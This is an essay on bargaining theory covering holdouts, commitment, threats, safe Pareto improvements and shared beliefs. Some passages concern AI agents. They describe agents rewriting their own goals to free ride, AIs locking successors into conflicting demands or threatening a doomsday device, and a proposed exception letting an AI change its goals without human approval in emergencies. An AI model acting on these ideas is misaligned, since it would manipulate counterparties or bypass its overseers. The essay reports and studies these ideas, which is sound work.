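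In another solution, exactly two people attend, because the lamp depends on both of them. But each of the ten would rather be among the eight who stay away. They would need another meeting to decide who attends, and people could stay away from that one too.

Coase's theorem assumes that the parties are already bargaining. Dixit and Olson argue that people who are free to make deals are also free to stay out of the negotiations. Requiring everyone to attend would solve this problem, but someone would have to enforce the requirement.

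An experiment on groups that fund a shared benefit supports this pessimism. *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, by Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, found that few people joined a group whose members had to take full account of one another's interests. Theory predicted that more people would join if the group required less of its members, but they didn't.

Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer had more success in 1986, when they extended their tests of Coase's ideas to groups of up to 20 people. The groups still usually reached efficient agreements. This is good evidence that many people can find and sign a profitable deal once they are brought together. But the experimenters had assembled the groups, so nobody had to decide whether to join the bargaining.

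### When everyone has a veto

Holdouts demand too much in return for consent that the others need. This is the opposite of the free-rider problem, in which a party tries to contribute too little towards something the others want.

Suppose a factory wants to open near 1,000 homes. Each household would put up with it for some amount between £0 and £100, which only that household knows. The average is £50, so the total harm is almost certain to be close to £50,000. If the factory is worth £60,000 to its owner, it should almost always open.

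But a household that would accept £20 can claim to need £100. The extra £80 is very unlikely to push the total above £60,000, so the household risks almost nothing by lying. To make honesty worthwhile, the owner would have to pay it about as much as a household that truly needs £100. Paying every household £100 would cost £100,000, which is over the £60,000 limit, so the factory wouldn't open.

George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite proved in 1990 that under conditions like these, when everyone must consent and no outsider adds money, the chance of a deal falls towards zero as the group grows, whatever procedure the group uses. A large group whose members each have a veto may achieve almost none of the possible gain, whereas the best procedure in the example with Ann's cart achieved 84 percent of it, even though both sides had secrets.

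A buyer in a large market can go to another seller, but the factory owner has to satisfy every household. The problem disappears if the factory is worth more than £100 per household, since the owner can then pay each household £100.

### Krier's neighbourhood club

Seb Krier saw that holdouts would be a problem for his plan to have AI agents bargain over everyday conflicts. In the Cosmos Institute's essay, a developer wants to build something ugly and needs the consent of every homeowner nearby. Krier suggests that the homeowners form a voluntary club. Each privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software combines these into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer to the developer. He argues that homeowners do best to enter their true figure, because an inflated one might prevent the deal, and everyone gets the same price, so "padding your number doesn't boost your check".

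This is wrong for at least one member of the club. Suppose Ann would accept £20,000, Bob would accept £30,000, and the building is worth £100,000 to the developer. If both are honest, the common price must be £30,000, because Bob would refuse anything lower. The developer pays £60,000 in total. If Bob instead enters £45,000, the common price rises to £45,000, the developer pays £90,000, and the deal still goes through. Bob's lie earns him and Ann an extra £15,000 each.

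Bob may not know whether his figure is the highest, but padding it slightly raises his payment if it is and makes no difference otherwise. He has to weigh the possible gain against the risk of losing the deal, just as Ann did when she asked £70 for a cart that was worth £40 to her.

A different way of setting the price doesn't solve the problem. If the developer pays each owner what they asked for, both have a reason to ask for more. If the developer names a fixed price of £25,000 each, neither owner gains by lying, but Bob refuses and a worthwhile project fails. To make honesty each owner's best choice and still complete every worthwhile deal, each owner would have to receive the most they could have asked for without preventing the deal, which is £70,000 for Ann and £80,000 for Bob. The developer has only £100,000, so someone else would have to add £50,000.

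A common price also tends to rise as the club grows, even if everybody is honest, because it has to satisfy the member who needs the most compensation. Suppose 100 homeowners would accept £1,000, £2,000, £3,000 and so on, up to £100,000. The building would do £5.05 million of harm, but paying everyone the highest figure would cost £10 million. A building worth £8 million would not go up, even though it is worth more than the harm it would do.

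Krier's claim would be right if the developer didn't need every owner to sell. Suppose three owners each have a suitable plot and would accept as little as £20,000, £30,000 and £45,000 respectively. The developer needs two plots and promises to pay both sellers the lowest price it turns down. If all three state their minimums honestly, the first two owners get £45,000 each, and neither can raise that by asking for more. Competition keeps the owners honest here, but it disappears if all of them must consent.

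### A tax on stated prices

To deal with owners who name absurd prices, Krier's essay proposes a tax in the style of the economist Arnold Harberger. Homeowners would regularly pay a percentage of the price they claimed, so someone who claimed their property was worth $10 million in order to block a building would pay tax on $10 million.

This would discourage the wildest claims. But suppose the tax is 5 percent a year. If Bob raises his figure from £30,000 to £45,000, he pays an extra £750 a year for the chance to gain £15,000. If he expects the developer to sign within a few years, he should still exaggerate. An owner who thinks no developer will come has the opposite incentive. She can save tax by claiming she would accept £5,000 when she needs £30,000, but she loses £25,000 if a developer does come. The tax encourages honesty only if its rate is close to the yearly chance that an owner's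 figure will set the price, and that chance differs from street to street.

Krier's second remedy is to make any group that blocks a project compensate the people who would have benefited. Suppose Bob claims £90,000 and the project fails. Given his true minimum of £30,000, the failure has wasted £50,000. But if the software accepts his claim, it calculates that the project would have done £110,000 of harm for £100,000 of benefit, so blocking it avoided a net loss and Bob owes nothing. To charge him correctly, the software would need his true minimum, which he is hiding.

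An AI agent that knew Bob very well might know that figure, but it works for Bob and may not disclose it. Both remedies also need someone who can make him pay, and if the club is voluntary, he can leave as soon as it bills him.

### Would better technology help?

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) examines whether superintelligent AI could make it possible to fund shared goods by voluntary contract. It focuses mainly on goods that many people want for moral reasons, such as less poverty in distant countries. Anyone who cares about poverty is pleased when it falls, whoever paid, so people who don't contribute can't be excluded from the benefit. Forethought expected advanced AI to make contracts easier to make and promises easier to believe, and was at first optimistic, but concluded that free riding is "surprisingly hard to escape".

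One possibility is an assurance contract, under which people pay only if enough others sign. If everyone must sign, nobody can free ride, but one stubborn or confused person can stop the project. If only 90 percent must sign, each person can hope to be among the 10 percent who benefit without paying.

Forethought calculated how this might work for 1,000 people who each value a dollar spent on the shared good at one cent. If 900 of them sign, each signer pays $1 and gets $9 of benefit. If everyone has the same probability of signing, signing and free riding are equally attractive when that probability is about 89.5 percent. That gives an average of about 895 signers, just short of 900, so the contract succeeds only about a third of the time.

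The contract is more likely to succeed when the gain is larger. Among 100 million people who value each dollar of shared spending at a tenth of a cent, it succeeds 99 percent of the time. If they value it at a thousandth of a cent, each would still get $900 of benefit for $1, but the contract succeeds only 0.001 percent of the time. With so many people, hardly anyone expects their own signature to matter. These figures assume that everyone knows what the good is worth to everyone else, so uncertainty about others' values does not cause the failure.

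Paying signers a small reward if the contract fails doesn't help much, because free riders hope it will succeed. Matching donations works only if someone provides the matching money. Forethought also cites a proof by Tatsuyoshi Saijo and Takehiko Yamato that certain kinds of voluntary scheme can't guarantee that everyone will contribute. The proof covers only schemes in which people decide once. Forethought has spent less time on schemes with several rounds, where people could see who had paid before and respond. Ostrom's villagers relied on this kind of monitoring, though Forethought doubts that social pressure works in communities of more than a few thousand people.

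For now, Forethought favours governments that can tax people to pay for goods they vote for, combined with a wide distribution of power. This structure is imposed, and Forethought acknowledges that some people will pay for things they don't value.

Agents that can rewrite their own goals would have a new way to free ride. Suppose an AI system designs contracts to fund a shared good and invites only the agents who care about it. An agent that expects this could change itself so that it no longer cares. It would then refuse any offer, so the designer would leave it out and the others would pay for something it used to want. If every agent does the same, nobody is left to pay. The designer could promise in advance to invite every agent that had ever cared, and to cancel the project if any of them refused. But that works only if the designer makes the promise before the agents change themselves,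 so each side has a reason to commit first.

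## Threats, commitments and enforcement

People can gain by committing first even if they can't rewrite their own goals. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, described a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. The seller knows what the house is worth to him, so she won't believe him if he says he can't go higher. He therefore makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he loses, along with $5,000, if he pays more than $16,000. Buying the house for $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, which is more than it is worth to him. Once the seller has seen the bet, she can either accept $16,000 or keep the house.

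Schelling concluded that in bargaining "weakness is often strength", because a side that cannot concede may force the other side to do so. Union leaders, for example, can stir up their members before wage talks until they would lose their own positions by accepting less than the members demand. A buyer can similarly commit to a maximum price by betting a third party that he won't pay more. This commitment is less secure, because the seller could offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer from the bet.

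The tactic backfires if both sides use it. Suppose the buyer and seller bargain by letter, and a signed offer is final. If the seller signs a demand for $19,000 before the buyer's lower signed offer arrives, neither can give way, and they lose a sale both wanted. Someone known to be unreachable has an advantage, because no message can deter them from committing.

### Both sides demand 60

Suppose Ann and Bob can divide 100 units but get nothing without a deal. Before they talk, each can secretly bind themselves to reject any share below 60. If neither does, they split the units equally.

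| | Bob stays flexible | Bob binds himself to 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stays flexible | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| Ann binds herself to 60 | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

Ann gains 10 by binding herself if Bob is flexible, and loses 40 if he has bound himself too. So she should take the risk if she thinks the chance that Bob has bound himself is below 20 percent. In the equilibrium where both behave alike, each binds themselves 20 percent of the time, so 4 percent of the time both do and they lose everything.

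Greedier demands are more dangerous. If the demand is 90 instead of 60, a flexible person facing a committed one gets only 10, and so risks little by committing too. Each person then commits 80 percent of the time, so 64 percent of the time both commit and get nothing.

In 1982 Vincent Crawford built a formal model of Schelling's argument in which attempts to commit can fail. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) recounts his finding that if attempts are unlikely enough to succeed, both sides attempt aggressive, incompatible commitments in the only equilibrium. The table illustrates why. If each attempt to commit to demanding 60 succeeds less than 20 percent of the time, Ann should make one even if she is certain that Bob is doing the same.

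Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007; final version 2008) added a small cost of committing and got a bleaker result. Suppose Ann and Bob each pay 1 unit to bind themselves to 50. Ann would get 50 anyway, so she can save the unit by staying flexible. But if Bob expects her to be flexible, he should demand nearly all of the 100 units. Ann then has almost nothing to lose by demanding everything as well. If each attempt to commit succeeds half the time, both will try, and a quarter of the time both will succeed and get nothing. Each then gets an average of 36.5 units after paying the cost, instead of 50.

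If attempts at commitment never fail, one side may take everything while the other doesn't bother to resist. If they can fail, conflict is very likely. Ellingsen and Miettinen concluded that the only alternative to damaging conflict was for one side to have nearly all the authority, a view close to Hobbes's.

The danger is much smaller if people can choose to back down. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) points out that in Crawford's model, neither side knows how much the other would lose by backing down. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) notes that when both sides know these losses and can choose whether to back down, theory predicts an efficient deal, and commitments affect only who gets what.

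Chlaß and Miettinen also tested commitments that nobody could revoke. Pairs of people divided €12. One player made a final offer, and if the pair failed to agree, that player got €2 and the other got nothing. In one version, the second player could commit to a minimum share before the offer. Most asked for about half, although theory predicts a demand for €10. In the other version, both players could commit at the same time, and both usually chose an equal split. In the later rounds of both versions, pairs earned almost all the available money, while pairs who couldn't commit still lost a significant amount to rejected offers.

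So the power to commit can help people who agree on what a reasonable deal is. An equal split of €12 is easy to think of. But two companies dividing a market might each prefer a principle that favours itself, and software that maximizes its owner's profit might not hold back as these players did.

Commitment causes more delay in groups where every member has a veto. In Miettinen and Vanberg's model, members can try to commit to a minimum share before each round of talks. Under unanimity, an equilibrium with wasteful delay always exists, and the delay gets worse as the group grows. If a deal can pass with even one member opposed, every equilibrium of the kind they study is efficient, because a member who demands too much may be left out of the deal.

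### Gaining from a threat

A person can also improve their share by making failure to agree worse for the other side. With fallbacks of 20 units for Ann and 30 for Bob, an equal split of the gain from their shared stall gave her 45 of the 100 units and him 55. Suppose Bob can threaten to wreck Ann's own stall if she refuses a deal, which would cost him 4 units. Without a deal, she would then earn nothing and he would earn 26. An equal split of the gain would now give Ann 37 and Bob 63, so Bob would earn 8 more units without having to carry out the threat.

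When two sides split the gain from a deal equally, a threat generally benefits the side making it if carrying it out would hurt the other side more. Diffractor's forum post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* gives the example of a harm that you don't care about but your opponent would pay $1,000 to avoid. Being able to inflict it should get you $500. Agents who expect to bargain this way have a reason to keep inventing nastier threats, even if they never carry any out.

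Diffractor traces the problem to the harmless-sounding assumption that having more options should never leave you worse off. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver whose car has no steering wheel will do well, because any sensible opponent swerves. Adding a steering wheel lets the opponent demand that this driver sometimes swerve.

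Threat-resistant solutions try to divide the gains so that neither side benefits from inventing threats. Diffractor suggests counting a fallback only if each side would really choose it once talks had failed. Bob would rather earn 30 than spend 4 units wrecking Ann's stall, so the original fallbacks stand and the split returns to 45 and 55. But there may be many such fallbacks to choose from, and it is unclear how to extend the idea to larger groups. One reader added that Bob could change his preferences before the talks so that he would really want to wreck the stall. Diffractor's later ROSE value is another attempt to solve the problem of threats.

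A formula can't protect Ann by itself. She also has to commit to resisting Bob's threat, because he will give it up only if he expects her to resist even if that means losing her stall.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

Being unable to commit can be just as harmful. Wars are a puzzle for bargaining theory because they destroy things that the two sides could have divided. Powell writes in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* that research since the mid-1990s has emphasized two explanations: private information and the inability to make binding promises. James Fearon set out both in 1995. The inability to make binding promises can lead to war even when neither side has private information.

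Suppose two states dispute a territory that will yield 100 units this year and 100 next year, and then nothing. A war costs each side 10 units, and the winner keeps the territory. The older power would win 80 percent of the time if they fought this year. Its rival is arming fast and would win 80 percent of the time if they fought next year.

If they fight now, the older power can expect 150 units and its rival 30. Both would prefer to divide the 200 units peacefully, with 160 for the older power and 40 for the rival. But the older power can get at most 100 of its 160 units this year, so the rival would have to give it the remaining 60 next year. By then the rival could expect 70 units from a war, so it would leave the older power no more than 30. Peace is therefore worth at most 130 units to the older power, so it attacks. The rival would promise 30 more units next year to prevent this, but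 nobody could make it keep the promise.

Daron Acemoglu argued in 2003 that rulers have the same problem with their subjects. Suppose a king takes 40 units a year from an economy that produces 100. Independent courts would raise production to 200 but end his power to tax. His subjects could pay him 60 units a year to accept the courts, and everyone would be better off. But once he had given up his power, they could stop paying. If he kept it and promised to take only 60, he could break his promise as soon as merchants had invested. An inefficient government can therefore last even if everyone knows of a better arrangement. Krier likewise conceded that no outside power could hold the state to its promises.

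### Contracts without property

Courts that enforce contracts might be enough to prevent such failures, even if the law doesn't say who owns what. Bar-Gill and Engel tested this by giving each pair of students a token that was worth 30 units to one student and nothing to the other. The second student made a single offer, which the first could accept or refuse. The experimenters enforced every agreement.

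| Version | What the second student sold | Average price asked | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure ownership | The token | 21.0 | 8 of 36 |
| Taking allowed | A promise not to take the token | 20.0 | 8 of 36 |
| Token destroyed without a contract | Agreement on who keeps the token | 19.0 | 7 of 36 |

Deals were about as common without property rights as with them. Describing the taking as stealing made no clear difference. Deals were slightly less common when the first student had earned the token. With 36 pairs in each version, the experiment could reliably detect only fairly large effects.

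This supports the idea that two people need enforceable contracts more than they need secure property to reach an efficient deal. But when taking was allowed, the second student was in effect asking for two thirds of the token's value as protection money. This is coercion when judged against what the first student would have had if left in peace, even though the deal was efficient. Buying safety would also be harder in a larger group because, as Bar-Gill and Engel acknowledge, the owner would need a contract with everyone who might take the token.

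### Promises that depend on other promises

Software agents may be able to make binding promises without a court. Suppose Ann and Bob each choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If neither does, each gets 2. If only one cooperates, that person gets 1 and the other gets 4. Each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, so without binding promises both refuse and get 2.

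Now suppose they write programs to decide for them, and each program can read the other. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a well-known solution. Ann submits a program that cooperates if Bob's program is identical to it and refuses otherwise. Bob then gets 3 if he submits the same program and at most 2 if he submits anything else. It is therefore an equilibrium for both to submit this program, and each can safely cooperate without trusting the other's good will.

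Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) and Adam Kalai and colleagues (2010) proved much more general results. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) summarizes them as showing that conditional commitments can support any possible outcome that gives each side at least what it could guarantee for itself. If Ann and Bob are dividing 100 units and get nothing without a deal, every split qualifies.

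There are also many bad outcomes in which neither side would gain by changing their program alone. Ann's program could propose that they take 10 units each and burn the other 80, and demand everything if Bob's program didn't match. Bob could do no better than match it, and if he did, Ann couldn't gain by changing her program either. The two also still have to agree on a split. If each program accepts only deals that give its owner 60 of the 100 units, they get nothing.

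DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes how two AIs could commit to incompatible demands. Each can lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of some resource, but each needs time to check what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before learning that the other has done the same. They could promise to back down if their demands conflicted, but each might fear that the other would exploit such a promise by demanding more.

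Freely offered side payments don't always help either. Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed in 2005 that people who can make binding offers to pay one another, depending on what each of them does, may still end up with an inefficient outcome. This can happen even if everyone is fully informed and contracts cost nothing. One reason is that a person can use an offer to commit to rejecting certain deals. Suppose Ann promises to pay Bob 60 units if she accepts less than 60. An equal split of 50 units each would then leave her 10 units worse off than no deal. If Bob has made no such promise, he has to let her have 60 to get a deal. People choose such offers to increase their own share, which may not increase the total.

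### Keeping the bargain and removing the war

If agents can't agree on a split, they may still be able to agree on a less harmful way to disagree. Oesterheld and Conitzer call such an arrangement a safe Pareto improvement. It makes everyone at least as well off as they would have been without it, however the bargaining would have turned out.

In the main example, two countries called Aliceland and Bobbesia want the same oil-rich desert. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission whose judgment it trusts more than its own. An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so both arm, and then each commission decides whether to demand the desert.

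| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Aliceland demands | −3, −3 (war) | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The parliaments can agree to send their commissions unarmed. If both commissions then demand the desert, there is no war, and each country gets 1. But the parliaments instruct the commissions to treat this outcome as if it were worth −3, the payoff from war. The commissions' incentives are therefore unchanged, and they should make the same choices as before. The countries now get 1 each when they would have gone to war, and every other outcome stays the same.

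In the one equilibrium where both commissions behave alike, each demands the desert a quarter of the time, so they would go to war one time in sixteen. The agreement raises each country's average result from 0.75 to 1. But the parliaments don't need to know these figures or agree about who would have won the desert, because the agreement is never worse for either country.

The instructions must depend on each other. If only Aliceland disarmed, Bobbesia could invade it. If Bobbesia's commission secretly knew that a clash was harmless, it would always demand the desert. Aliceland's commission would still treat a clash as a disaster, so it would have to give way if it expected that demand.

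The same method can work with less drastic changes. Sauerberg and Oesterheld let the two sides burn money, pay each other, or make contracts with outsiders that depend on the game's outcome. These options made safe Pareto improvements available much more often in randomly generated games, especially when the sides could pay each other.

A single agent can also make threats less harmful by adopting a surrogate goal. Suppose a rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the market. Bob could give his AI agent the surrogate goal of preventing the rival from burning $100, and make this goal as important to the agent as preventing the advertisements. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, and this threat is just as likely to work. If the agent refuses and the rival burns the money, Bob's business is not harmed.

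In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to build this behaviour into language models. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a harmless one that would be equally burdensome to the threatener. A model passed if it was equally likely to give in to either threat. Training the model on examples or splitting the task into three steps worked much better than only explaining the idea in a prompt. In the three-step method, the model checks for a harmless threat in one prompt, rewrites it as an ordinary threat in a second, and decides how to respond in a third, without seeing the original. This method also had the fewest side effects on the models' other behaviour.

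These results suggest that a surrogate goal is technically feasible, but the rival must also believe in it. If an agent cares equally about both threats, the rival has no particular reason to choose the harmless one. The designer could make the agent slightly less willing to give in to real threats, but this would put Bob at greater risk of harm from a rival that hadn't noticed the surrogate goal.

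### Would agents accept the arrangement?

An arrangement can leave all agents better off once they have all adopted it, but each may still have reasons to stay out. DiGiovanni's agenda, published in 2026 by the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems, treats this as the main open question.

Suppose one AI demands half of the influence over a successor's values. A second demands 80 percent and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get its way. They could keep these demands but agree that if the talks failed, they would fight for control without the device. Both would gain if the second AI would otherwise have used it. But if the second AI knew in advance that failed talks would be less terrible, it might demand 90 percent. The first should therefore accept only if the second's demands are the same as they would have been without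 the agreement. That is hard to prove because no one can observe what the second AI would have demanded otherwise.

The first AI might also worry that others will refuse to limit the damage themselves and will bargain harder against anyone willing to do so. The two AIs might also disagree about how to limit the damage. One might insist on a simulated war and the other on a lottery, if each expected to do better under its own choice, and they would then have to bargain over which to use.

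In 2024 DiGiovanni and colleagues found conditions under which agents would each choose to join a scheme for replacing conflict with something better. Under the scheme, an agent never offers the other side more than it would have got if all its demands had been met. Since a tougher bargainer can't gain more from the offer than from the other side's surrender, the offer gives it little reason to be tougher. The proof assumes that agents commit independently of one another and can check how the others' programs would have responded to different commitments. It also assumes that they don't expect agents who refuse to join to punish those who do. DiGiovanni wants to find out how far researchers can relax these assumptions.

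Two AI systems could fail in this way even if each were well aligned with its owner's goals, because the owners may want the same market or territory. A more intelligent system won't necessarily be able to predict which of many possible deals its opponent is about to insist on. Being able to read each other's code could make things worse, because a threat is more tempting to make when the other side can verify it. And if a system waits to think more carefully, its opponent may commit first.

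The best reply is that capable systems would understand all this too. Both would prefer a simulated war to a real one, and they could accept the simulated one without first agreeing on what was fair. DiGiovanni also expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default. This is a good reason to doubt that mature systems with time to prepare would destroy what they were fighting over.

Earlier AI systems are more worrying, because an early system or a hasty developer could make a commitment that rules out a safer arrangement later. For example, a developer might, as a precaution, forbid an AI to change its goals without human approval. That would stop the AI from adopting a surrogate goal in an emergency when it couldn't reach anyone. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for that case and plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without first considering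 the alternatives.

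## Agents who disagree about the facts

Disagreement about the facts can prevent deals between bargainers, but it can also lead to deals they would never make if they had the same beliefs.

Suppose Ann and Bob own a machine that only one of them can use each day. Ann thinks the chance of rain on any day is 80 percent, and Bob thinks it is 20 percent. If they share it equally, each gets it half the time. If Ann gets it on wet days and Bob on dry ones, each expects to have it 80 percent of the time, even if neither cares about the weather itself.

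### Giving weight to the better forecaster

Harsanyi's theorem about merged agents assumes everyone agrees on the probabilities. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) worked out what changes when they disagree. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) developed the result for any agent that serves several owners, such as a household robot or an AI system shared by two countries.

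The agent starts with a weight for each owner, which the owners settle by bargaining. To be Pareto efficient, it must then update each weight after everything it observes:

new weight = old weight × the probability that owner gave to what happened

At each step, it chooses the action with the highest value of:

(Ann's weight × Ann's expected utility by her own beliefs) + (Bob's weight × Bob's expected utility by his own beliefs)

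| | Ann's weight | Bob's weight | Ann's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| After one wet day | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 80% |
| After two wet days | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 94% |
| After a wet day and a dry day | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 50% |

Ann and Bob each judge a plan in advance by multiplying its value to them in every possible future by the probability they give that future, then adding up the results. An efficient plan maximizes a weighted sum of their two totals. Ann gives two wet days a probability of 0.64 and Bob gives them 0.04, so with equal weights of 0.5, what the agent does in that future counts for 0.5 × 0.64 in Ann's part of the sum and 0.5 × 0.04 in Bob's. An efficient plan therefore favours Ann after two wet days. If Ann and Bob had the same beliefs, both weights would shrink by the same factor,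 which would give Harsanyi's fixed weights.

If Ann and Bob care only about how many days they get, the machine goes each day to whoever has more weight. By the third day, this is the person whose predicted weather has occurred more often, and each expects to get the machine about 90 percent of the time. Each expects this arrangement to be better for them than making a new bet every morning.

Critch and Russell describe a robot that can halve a cake between two people or give it all to one of them. Both people value a whole cake at 30 and half at 20. One is 90 percent sure that the cake will be red, and the other is 90 percent sure that it will be green. If the robot gives the whole cake to the first person when it is red and to the second when it is green, each expects 27 instead of the 20 from half a cake. No agent that gives each person's values a fixed weight can match this. It always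 halves the cake if each person's weight is between a third and two thirds of the total, and if one person's weight is more than two thirds, it always gives that person the whole cake.

The formula penalizes bad forecasts heavily. If Bob had called rain impossible, one wet day would permanently reduce his weight to zero. Ann can gain weight relative to Bob even if her own forecast is wrong. If it rains on six days out of ten, her forecast is 20 percentage points too high and his is 40 points too low, and her weight ends up 16 times his.

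Critch listed several problems that the formula leaves open. An agent that serves only Ann is also Pareto efficient, so the owners still have to bargain over the starting weights, and Bob will refuse any that leave him worse off than he would be with his own machine. The owners may also gain by misstating their beliefs. After ten wet days, Bob's weight is about a millionth of Ann's, which gives him a strong incentive to abandon the arrangement. Critch and Russell acknowledge that such contracts help only if people will still honour them once the bets are settled.

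### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Ann and Bob's expected shares of the machine add up to 160 percent, so at least one of them is mistaken. If the chance of rain is really 50 percent, the deal gives each of them half the days, as equal sharing would. The bet over the cake looks worse because, whatever the true chance of red, one person gets a cake worth 30 and the other gets nothing, while two halves would be worth 40 in total.

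Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that this kind of agreement doesn't show that a deal is good. He imagines a poor country with old crafts and a gentle way of life, where everyone wants a bridge to its booming neighbour. Half the people want the old way of life to disappear and expect the bridge to end it. The other half love the old way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience. Mongin calls their agreement spurious unanimity, because they want the same thing for incompatible reasons. He concludes that a donor shouldn't fund the bridge on the grounds that everybody wants it, though it may still be a good idea.

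The same can happen when people choose rules. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment each believe that more than two thirds of voters are on their side, so both welcome a rule requiring two-thirds approval. This is a problem for the hope that bargainers will agree on their own rules, since people may accept a rule unanimously because they all expect to win under it.

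Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a test for telling such deals from better ones. Everyone involved must prefer the deal, and there must be at least one belief that, if they all held it, would lead them all to prefer it. The agreement about the machine fails this test because Ann gains only if the chance of rain is above 50 percent and Bob only if it is below.

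Many deals between people who disagree pass the test. Suppose an entrepreneur gives her company a 90 percent chance of success and an investor gives it 30 percent. The investor puts in $1 million and will get half of the $9 million profit if the company succeeds. He gains on average if the chance of success is above about 18 percent, and she gains at any chance above zero because she is risking none of her own money. Both would still want the deal if they agreed on 50 percent, so the deal doesn't depend on their disagreement.

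In *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (2013), Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues consider a stricter test, under which each person must also think the deal is good for the others. Suppose the entrepreneur would have to work 16 hours a day for three years. The investor might be glad to fund her but think that a 30 percent chance of success isn't worth that much work for her. The deal then passes the first test but fails the stricter one.

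A defender of free bargaining can reply that no one outside the deal is in a position to say who is wrong. Ann and Bob know that they disagree about the rain, and both choose to take the risk. A bet on oil prices can also be mathematically identical to swapping an apple for a banana. Some theorists treat probabilities as only a way of describing a person's choices, which would make the bet no more objectionable than the swap.

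Gilboa and colleagues answer that people ask experts how warm Greenland will become, but not which fruit they themselves prefer. Their test doesn't require a judge who knows the true probability, only a single belief under which everyone would gain from the deal. The test does require people to agree on what could happen, because any deal can pass if they include a far-fetched possibility in which it brings everyone eternal bliss.

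Gilboa and colleagues imagine a regulator asking a pension fund and an investment bank to name a single belief under which both gain from a trade. Free bargainers have no regulator to apply this test, and each deal based on conflicting forecasts is rational for each side when they make it. The danger comes later, when events prove one of them wrong and that person wants to get out of the deal.

### Why a group can't just average

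A group might try to avoid such bets by forming a shared belief and a shared set of values. Suppose the robot averages its two owners' forecasts for the cake, which makes red and green equally likely, and also averages their utilities. It then values the bet at 15 and halving the cake at 20, so it halves the cake even though both owners prefer the bet.

Other ways of combining beliefs don't solve the problem. *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) considers groups that derive their beliefs only from their members' beliefs and their values only from their members' values. It proves that such a group can accept every belief its members all share and make Pareto efficient decisions only if it adopts one member's beliefs and ignores everyone else's. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals'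 preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) finds a similar impossibility for a wider range of preferences than expected utility allows.

A group can avoid this problem if it doesn't have to follow every unanimous preference. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler showed in 2004 that a group can average both its members' beliefs and their values if it has to follow their unanimous preferences only where they agree about the relevant probabilities. It could then refuse the bet on the cake.

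Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, also requires the group to learn from evidence as a rational individual would, and finds that the group must then average its members' beliefs geometrically. If Ann thinks the odds of rain are 4 to 1 and Bob thinks they are even, the group multiplies 4 by 1 and takes the square root, which gives odds of 2 to 1, or a probability of 67 percent. An ordinary average of their probabilities, 80 and 50 percent, would be 65 percent.

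Critch's agent instead gives its owners every bet they want and never forms a single belief for the group. It uses Ann's forecast to judge what is good for Ann, and Bob's to judge what is good for Bob. So agents who merge must choose whether the group will have one coherent view of the world or always do what its members unanimously want.

### When confidence prevents a deal

Suppose Ann and Bob both claim an inheritance of 100 units. Each thinks they have an 80 percent chance of winning in court, and a trial would cost each of them 10. Each therefore expects 70 from a trial and won't settle for less. A settlement would need to total 140 units to satisfy both, so they go to court and end up with 80 between them.

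They could settle if they were less confident. If each saw a 60 percent chance of winning, both would expect 50 from a trial after legal costs and could split the inheritance equally. In general, they can settle as long as their estimates of their own chances add up to no more than 120 percent, because saving 20 units in legal costs makes up for as much as 20 percentage points of excess confidence.

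Economists have used this argument to explain strikes and lawsuits since John Hicks wrote about wages in 1932. Muhamet Yildiz found that when people are optimistic about their own bargaining power, more optimism doesn't always make agreement harder, although the argument seems to imply that it does.

Suppose Ann and Bob are dividing a surplus that loses a tenth of its value each day, and tomorrow is the last day. Whoever makes the final offer tomorrow can keep nearly everything. If Ann and Bob are each certain that they will make that offer, each expects to get nearly 90 percent of today's surplus by waiting, so they can't agree today.

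Now suppose there is no last day, and Ann and Bob are each certain of making every offer from tomorrow on. If Ann makes today's offer, Bob expects to make tomorrow's, just as he would in Rubinstein's model, where the two sides take turns making offers. As in that model, they agree immediately, with Ann keeping 53 percent and Bob getting 47.

Lasting optimism makes both Ann and Bob stubborn, so neither gains much from making the offers. Ann may be sure that she will make tomorrow's offer, but she knows Bob will reject anything below 47 percent of what is left. *Bargaining without a Common Prior* (Yildiz, 2003) shows more generally that people agree immediately if they will stay optimistic enough for long enough, although excessive optimism can cause delay in other cases.

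The result doesn't help Ann and Bob with the inheritance, because it applies to bargaining without outside options. They can go to court, which will award the whole sum to the winner however stubborn the loser is.

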